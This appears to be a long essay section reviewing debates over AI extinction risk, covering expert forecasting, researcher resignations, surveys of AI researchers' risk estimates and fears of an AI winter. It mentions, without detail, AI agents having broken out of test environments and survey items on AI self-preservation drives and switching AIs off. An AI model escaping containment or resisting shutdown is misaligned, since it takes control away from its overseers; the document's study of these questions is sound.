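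*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on psychologists' research into when experts judge well. Experts do best on tasks that repeat, that they can break into parts and, above all, that give quick feedback. An engineer improving a classifier has all of this, because the error rate after each change shows whether it helped. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI makes one guess about one event and may die before anyone can check it. Years of practice improving classifiers do little to improve that guess.

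Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. People predict the first kind tolerably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, because mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove one. Ng and Brooks both thought human-level AI needed ideas that nobody had yet, so by their own account they were making the harder kind of prediction.

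*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper, examined five well-known cases and found experts generally overconfident. Two of the cases count against ranking forecasters by profession. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, expected a significant advance from one summer's work. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued in the 1960s that AI's early successes would not carry over to harder problems, and for decades he was closer to the truth than they were.

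Judging danger also takes other kinds of knowledge. Whether a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off is partly a question of decision theory. Whether companies would release a machine they could not control depends on competition and law, and AI researchers have no special training in either. But they do know more than most people about whether a proposed safeguard would work in a real system. That question is a large part of the dispute, and their knowledge of it is a good reason to give Russell's opinion more weight than Hawking's.

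None of this gives outsiders any authority. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that non-experts face all the same difficulties, and that nobody has a reason to trust them in the first place. An outsider's case therefore has to be judged on its argument alone. As a test, Armstrong and Sotala suggested asking whether a prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons fails this test, because without his name there is nothing in it to assess. Bostrom's book passes in that a reader can check its steps without knowing who wrote it.

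### The study that Brooks cited

Armstrong and Sotala also compared expert and non-expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. From a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date, reduced each to a single year, and classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. About 34% of the expert predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

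Brooks cited this analysis in the same essay that began by separating people in AI from people in tech. If the analysis was right, it undercut that opening.

However, the result came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person had arrived at a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry appeared 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave a proper argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Good, Moravec and Schmidhuber were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

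Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. They give Brooks some support, since futurists expected human-level AI sooner than most AI researchers did. But the people trying to build general AI expected it soonest, and those with no connection to AI or futurism expected it latest. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the figures can't show which group was right.

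### From outsiders to the wrong insiders

After Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio joined the warnings in 2023, it was no longer plausible to say that the people who built AI were not worried. Popular Science had counted Bengio among the "genuine" researchers.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories were not outsiders, though the statement does not predict extinction and people could sign it without expecting one.

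On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He had spent about three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME article reprinted by The Bhutanese, Booth (2026) pointed out that many of the prominent people who left before him had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped to build the capabilities he feared.

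In the *Libération* interview, Michael Jordan told Cerf that many of the worried young people at these companies "aren't really engineers" but come from philosophy, the humanities and other fields. He called them naive and said they had never worked where people develop real products with discipline. He added that those who resign claim to be giving up money even though they already have their stock options.

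Coxon is a poor example of an outsider. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of his. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. The description also doesn't fit the best-known signatories of the July statement, who include Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram.

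Jordan also set a higher standard than the sceptics of 2015, for whom building AI was enough to qualify someone to warn about it. He discounted Hinton because Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, a test that would disqualify many academic computer scientists on both sides of the debate. A better argument within his complaint is that people who have run chemical plants or aircraft programmes know how to keep dangerous machinery under control, and few AI researchers have that experience. This is a good reason to bring such engineers into the laboratories, but it does not show that the laboratories are safe without them.

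### Belonging to a movement

Goertzel, who wants to build general AI, granted that Coxon was "the real thing technically". But he objected in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon had belonged to effective altruism before working on AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and one wing of the movement prioritizes preventing catastrophes that would cut off humanity's long-term future. As evidence, Goertzel cited a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics, and second-hand reports of a scholarship from a foundation close to the movement. He concluded that effective altruism had shaped how Coxon saw everything inside the companies. Two weeks later, LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I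 think he’s completely deluded’*.

Goertzel's point about the order of events matters because if someone takes a job at a laboratory because they already fear AI, their fear is not evidence of what they found there. An unknown number of the 1,171 signatories may have done this, so their statement is weaker evidence than if all of them had arrived unworried. A commenter raised a similar objection to Alexander's list in 2015, comparing AI researchers who expect superintelligence with astrophysicists who expect to find life on Mars, since people who believe in such things are more likely to enter the field.

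Alexander replied that he could accept people distrusting insiders as biased, but not if they also distrusted outsiders as ignorant, because the two rules together exclude everyone. Another commenter objected that insiders could still be biased and outsiders ignorant. That is logically possible, but someone who believes both cannot rely on experts who say AI is safe either, and has to look at the arguments.

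Sceptics have affiliations too. In 2015 Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, companies with an interest in the public welcoming AI. LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, and discussed its plans in the interview with Forlini. The worried executives also have something to gain, since talk of a technology powerful enough to end humanity may help to sell it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) looked for the root causes of scepticism and suggested ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Much as Goertzel did with Coxon, he tried to explain why people hold a view instead of asking whether it is true.

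A hidden motive matters most when someone asks others to take a claim on trust, and Coxon asked them to take little on trust. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Outsiders can check the claim about speed against published tests of AI models, and the claim about control against the incidents that the companies have disclosed.

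## What surveys of AI researchers show

The lists of experts that Ramez Naam and Scott Alexander compiled in May 2015 showed that the field had both worried and unworried researchers, but not how many there were of each. Estimating that requires asking many researchers the same question. Several groups have done so since 2012, and most disputes about their results concern what the questions meant and who chose to answer them.

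### The survey behind Bostrom's dates

The estimates of human-level AI in Bostrom's book came from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31% (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

Respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then had to assume that such a machine would exist some day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

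| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

Over all 170 replies, the average chance was 18% for an extremely bad outcome and 13% for one that was bad on balance. Müller and Bostrom added these together and reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad result. But 115 of the replies came from people at conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The 29 respondents in the most-cited group put the combined chance of the two bad outcomes at 21%. The 8% chance of existential catastrophe that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in 2014 came from this group.

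Some sceptics refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised early AI, told them the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, they pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, but only three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but two people are too few to show whether the results were skewed.

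### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied on surveys like this one, and ran his own in March 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent it for him to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with a long record of important work in AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of them replied, or 41%. The survey had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. The published percentages convert to whole people:

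| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the 74 people in the last two rows and wrote that for them superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The news site BioEdge repeated the figure in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, along with some of the fellows' comments. One fellow expected superintelligence to take "Centuries most likely. But not never."

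Those 74 people disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever come. Twenty thought it never would, and 54 thought it would. Including the six who expected it sooner, 60 of the 80 respondents thought it would come. The 54 may also have disagreed about when, because someone who expected it in 2045 and someone who expected it in the year 3000 had to choose the same answer.

The survey also didn't measure whether respondents were afraid of superintelligence. A fellow who expected it to arrive in 2060 would have ticked "more than 25 years" whether they thought it would probably kill everyone or would cure cancer.

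The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 as their median date for an even chance of human-level AI, 34 years after Etzioni's poll. They gave only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. A researcher with these typical views would also have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, yet the group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

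### The reply and the apology

Stuart Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so he was among the experts whom the article presented as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote a reply that began by objecting that Etzioni had ignored the book's argument. That argument did not depend on superintelligence being near, so evidence that it was far off did not count against it.

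Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni's subtitle promised to tell readers what "the people who should really know" thought about the threat, but that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited authors who answered him saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's results could have been predicted from Bostrom's, and that Etzioni could just as well have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

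Etzioni's poll seemed to refute concerns about superintelligence because he treated "more than 25 years" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell replied that if people should ignore any catastrophe most experts place more than 25 years away, they should also ignore climate change. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. They added that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people managed to control AI.

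Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, though they overstated the strength of Bostrom's survey. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers but did not mention that 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "Bad" in their figure also includes outcomes well short of catastrophe. Etzioni's poll, with 80 replies and a higher response rate, was arguably the better measure of when senior AI researchers expected superintelligence.

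Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly and short. He wrote that he should not have quoted one of the fellows calling Bostrom a professional scaremonger and likening him to Donald Trump, and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology. He said that all three of them wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data, and that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". He thought they also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences, but didn't answer the objection that his poll never mentioned a threat.

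His own view was less dismissive than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. Many of the 54 fellows may have agreed, though nobody asked them about this.

### Surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed many more people. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who published at leading AI conferences in the previous year. In 2016, 352 people replied, or 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next two rounds, which drew replies from 738 people (17%) in 2022 and 2,778 (15%) in October 2023.

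These surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had: it exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among the same five kinds of outcome, with the worst now described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5% in all three years.

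Researchers also answered one of three questions that named extinction directly and did not ask them to assume anything. These are the 2023 results:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Replies | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
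| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That share fell over the next year, as ChatGPT became famous, and the average answer fell from 14% to 9%. Both figures fell even though respondents had come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, with the date for an even chance of it moving from 2060 to 2047.

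In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Sceptics can also point to the 55% who said that concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

Russell argues that a machine will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, which is close to what Etzioni told Inverse. In 2023, however, 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016.

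Other surveys found similar concern, with somewhat lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, answered by 524 of 2,652 researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and others, in which 36% of 327 language researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part.

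### How wording moves the dates

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked for the same forecast in different ways and got very different answers, which is a reason to be wary of quoting a single date. Respondents asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 40 years for an even chance. Others first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then said when machines would be able to do all jobs. Their median was 90 years.

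A machine that can do every task can do every job, so respondents should not have forecast all tasks earlier than all jobs, but they did. They even expected machines to manage every human task ten years before machines could replace an AI researcher. The gap between tasks and jobs remained in 2023, when the combined forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs.

Researchers' answers also depend on whether they are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, those asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence said in 40 years, but those asked how likely it was in 40 years said 30%. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away under one form of the question and 34 under the other. Etzioni and Bostrom could each have found support among the same researchers by wording the question differently.

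The answers about extinction varied much less, but they were not fully consistent either. The median probability was 5% for AI destroying humanity in any way and 10% for it doing so through loss of control, even though the second probability can't be higher than the first. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. But a difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey may come just from a phrase that brings a particular scenario to mind.

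### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were much more likely to respond, the median risk estimate would be too high.

Some well-known researchers chose not to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled, read the 2023 questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume a machine that not everyone expects. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers.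 She suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Several critics noted that funders close to effective altruism had paid for the work.

Grace answered most of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and respondents could earn $50, which should have drawn in people with no interest in the risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Seniority made little difference to the answers, which is evidence against Mitchell's worry. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but not to the three direct questions about extinction, where respondents gave similar or higher numbers.

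Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5%, and campaigners cannot have produced that figure. People who consider the question silly may still tend to delete the email. A vague invitation only partly prevents this, since some recipients know who AI Impacts are. When Grace asked people in 2024 why they had declined, two of the twelve who replied gave reasons of this sort.

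Known differences in who took part could bias the results in either direction. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but they gave extinction a higher probability and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2016 their combined forecast was 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

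### What a median of 5% means

Newspapers reported the 2023 result as researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. That sounds like an agreed estimate, and there wasn't one. The median is only the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. Ten invented researchers could give these:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The ten hypothetical answers have a median of 5%, though only two of them are 5%. A few high answers raise the average to 16.3%, and four of the ten are at least 10%. Real answers to the general extinction question were fairly similar, with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Someone can therefore accurately quote the median to make the field sound calm, or the average or the 47% to make it sound alarmed.

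The question also covers outcomes other than death, since "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could describe a world in which people live on but never again control their own future. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low.

People may also use small percentages loosely. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. If AI researchers are equally loose, an answer of "5%" could mean a much smaller probability. Grace doubts this, because somebody who means one in a million and feels they must enter a whole number would put 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give slightly higher figures.

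Researchers who put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10% are more plausibly expressing ignorance than measuring risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a 10% estimate inside a laboratory as possible shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", and noted that hardly anyone would board an aircraft on those odds. But researchers who give such estimates because they can't rule out extinction aren't dismissing the danger.

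### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field wanted to know what lay behind such different numbers. In a survey of 111 people, with a response rate of 10%, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked how far they agreed with common objections to the worry. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Several of the objections were the ones that Ng, LeCun and Etzioni had made:

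| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce it | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
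| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Since 42% of respondents agreed that it was too far away to worry about and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or thought that other people should be the ones to worry.

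The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, an off switch would be enough, and others exaggerated the risk. Those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to want more caution. LeCun and Russell divided in the same way in their 2019 argument.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the claim that Elliot Olds accused LeCun of never addressing. Field concluded that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry may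 be more likely to read about them, while those who find the subject implausible may see no reason to. Field's sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers, about 9% of the total, came through a fellowship in which he had taken part.

### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey seems to contradict Grace's. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They objected to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because this treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Instead they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

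In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was named most often, by 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or about equalled the risks.

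This is good evidence about priorities, and it counts against the claim that extinction is the field's main concern. It doesn't show that 97% think extinction is unlikely. A researcher can give it a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Grace's respondents fit that description, since 86% of them considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. No single worry dominated O'Donovan's results, and another 4% of respondents wrote about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. If few people mentioned both this and extinction, the two answers together were about as common as mentions of job losses.

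O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024, before AI agents had broken out of any test environment. They also summarise two other surveys. One covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The other covered 2,352 AI scientists. Luye Bao and colleagues put 41% of them in a group that saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 9.5% in the group they called sceptical.

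*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, so the mix of interviewees affects the overall result.

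*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risk areas that concerned them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and dangerous AI capabilities with 21.6%. The answers were as scattered as in O'Donovan's survey, although these experts chose from a list of 24 areas.

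### How far the answers can be trusted

Surveys can show whether worry is rare among AI researchers even when response rates are poor. About 1,000 published AI researchers, or one in twenty of everyone Grace contacted for her 2023 survey, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. One in twenty would be the true share only if all of the roughly 17,000 people who ignored her invitation thought the risk was zero. The true share is almost certainly much higher, since the non-respondents can't all have been that confident.

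Concern about machines taking over wasn't rare among earlier researchers either. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Popular Science was therefore wrong to suggest in 2015 that "genuine" researchers knew better than to worry. However, no survey has found that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

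These surveys don't establish whether the worry is justified. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis, and Grace doesn't claim they had. In 2023, only about one in ten respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Grace defends the survey as a check on the old assumption that nobody in AI is worried, and as a reason to investigate properly. Müller and Bostrom likewise said they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

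AI has already reached some milestones earlier than researchers forecast, which gives little reason to rely on their more distant forecasts. Grace's respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. That put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest, but Anthropic's Claude settled the long-open invariant subspace problem in December 2026. Experts also disagree widely about such milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Grace's respondents underestimated AI's mathematical ability, but there has not yet been a chance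 to test how well researchers judge what a superintelligent machine would do to people.

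## The fear of public backlash, overregulation and another AI winter

A researcher who gave catastrophe a 5% chance could still think it unwise to tell a journalist so. AI had lost funding before, and many people in the field blamed careless public claims. They worried that frightening talk would turn voters and politicians against AI, lead to bad laws and cause another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest.

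### What ended the earlier booms

In 1972 Britain's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. He reported that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised", and the government ended its support for AI at most British universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, had hoped for a system that could take voice commands from a pilot, but Carnegie Mellon University delivered one that understood speech only if the words came in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled the contract, which was worth $3 million a year.

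Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. By 1984 some veterans were nervous enough about this to hold a panel at the main American AI conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a big military programme failing, every start-up closing and researchers renaming their projects to hide their connection with AI. Some colleagues already called this scenario the "AI Winter", though he thought it unlikely.

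Roger Schank of Yale described how an AI winter might come about. Large companies, he said, had set up AI groups full of people who barely knew the subject. The groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, expected government money to continue. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the military programme cancelled new spending on AI the next year.

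In a 2015 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, LeCun said he disliked hearing that deep learning works just like the brain, because such talk leads to hype. He said AI had gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver", a remark excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. Three years later, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quoted the same remark and recommended hard work and "calculated silence" as the only way to prevent another winter.

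But in all of these stories, funders left because AI did less than its makers had promised. Nobody cut funding in 1974 or 1987 for fear that AI would work too well. Another cause was that expert systems needed special hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that the winter of the 1970s never happened, because the research community kept growing. Membership of one large society for AI researchers almost tripled between 1973 and 1978.

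The history of AI winters is a good reason not to oversell AI, but warnings about its dangers didn't cause any of the funding collapses. Genetically modified crops were a better precedent for fearing a backlash. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 because the public was alarmed, although no accident had harmed consumers.

### Alarm at the headlines

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 set off fears of a public backlash within days. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of turning a mild document into a call to protect humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm the hysteria and raise more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that might break the law by digging too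 deeply into an applicant's data. He said people could worry about an AI takeover, but it was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible and was alarmed that reporters wrote about almost nothing but superintelligence.

According to a forum user's summary of one of his talks, LeCun also thought there was some risk, but less than the public believed, so he wanted people to discuss it without acting on it yet.

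Etzioni told Dafoe and Russell in November 2016 that the media's misrepresentation of Bostrom was a "major concern", but that a White House report on AI had eased his concern somewhat. The report, published the month before, advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

Etzioni still worried that fear would slow the field down. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Expert Etzioni* describes an October 2017 lecture in which he opposed a moratorium on AI and the tax on robots that Bill Gates had suggested. He said China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so if America slowed down, "we very much do so at our peril". But he wanted a rule requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human.

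The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology idea. In January 2016 the award went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who received 27% of a public vote on ten candidates. The other candidates included Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science, and the campaign to ban killer robots. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, and so were likely to "erode support for more research, development, and adoption" (ITIF, 2016). He acknowledged the irony that few people invested as much in AI as Musk did.

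In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk and that they should regulate it before it did harm. Howard replied in *Apocalyptomania* that Musk was wrong and that people who give this warning rarely spell out the argument. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive and LeCun's employer, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Their quarrel got far more attention than the question of what a regulator would have done in 2017, which neither answered in detail.

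### Nuclear engineers and electricity

Zuckerberg had also said that arguing against AI meant "arguing against safer cars". Two years later, Russell quoted this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* and returned to his comparison with nuclear engineers, asking whether they are "against electricity". He thought Zuckerberg had it backwards, because there will be no benefits if nobody deals with the risks.

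Russell's evidence was what accidents had done to nuclear power. The industry's growth slowed after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and from 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990. When Russell wrote, after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany was planning to do the same, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies would take care of AI's risks. Russell answered that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could fail.

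People who fear a backlash can also cite the history of nuclear power. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and official investigators expected almost no harm to health, yet the accident helped turn Americans against nuclear power. American utilities had already been cancelling reactors, partly because of rising costs. But the worst of the fear followed real accidents, and engineers probably could not have prevented it by keeping quiet about the risks beforehand.

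AI researchers had heard similar advice at the 1984 panel. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told them that the "flip side" of the public's exaggerated hopes was exaggerated fears about surveillance, lost jobs and losing control over their lives. He saw no point in dismissing these fears as neurotic and urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He thought reporters would not have to strain for alarming headlines if researchers had something substantive to say about it.

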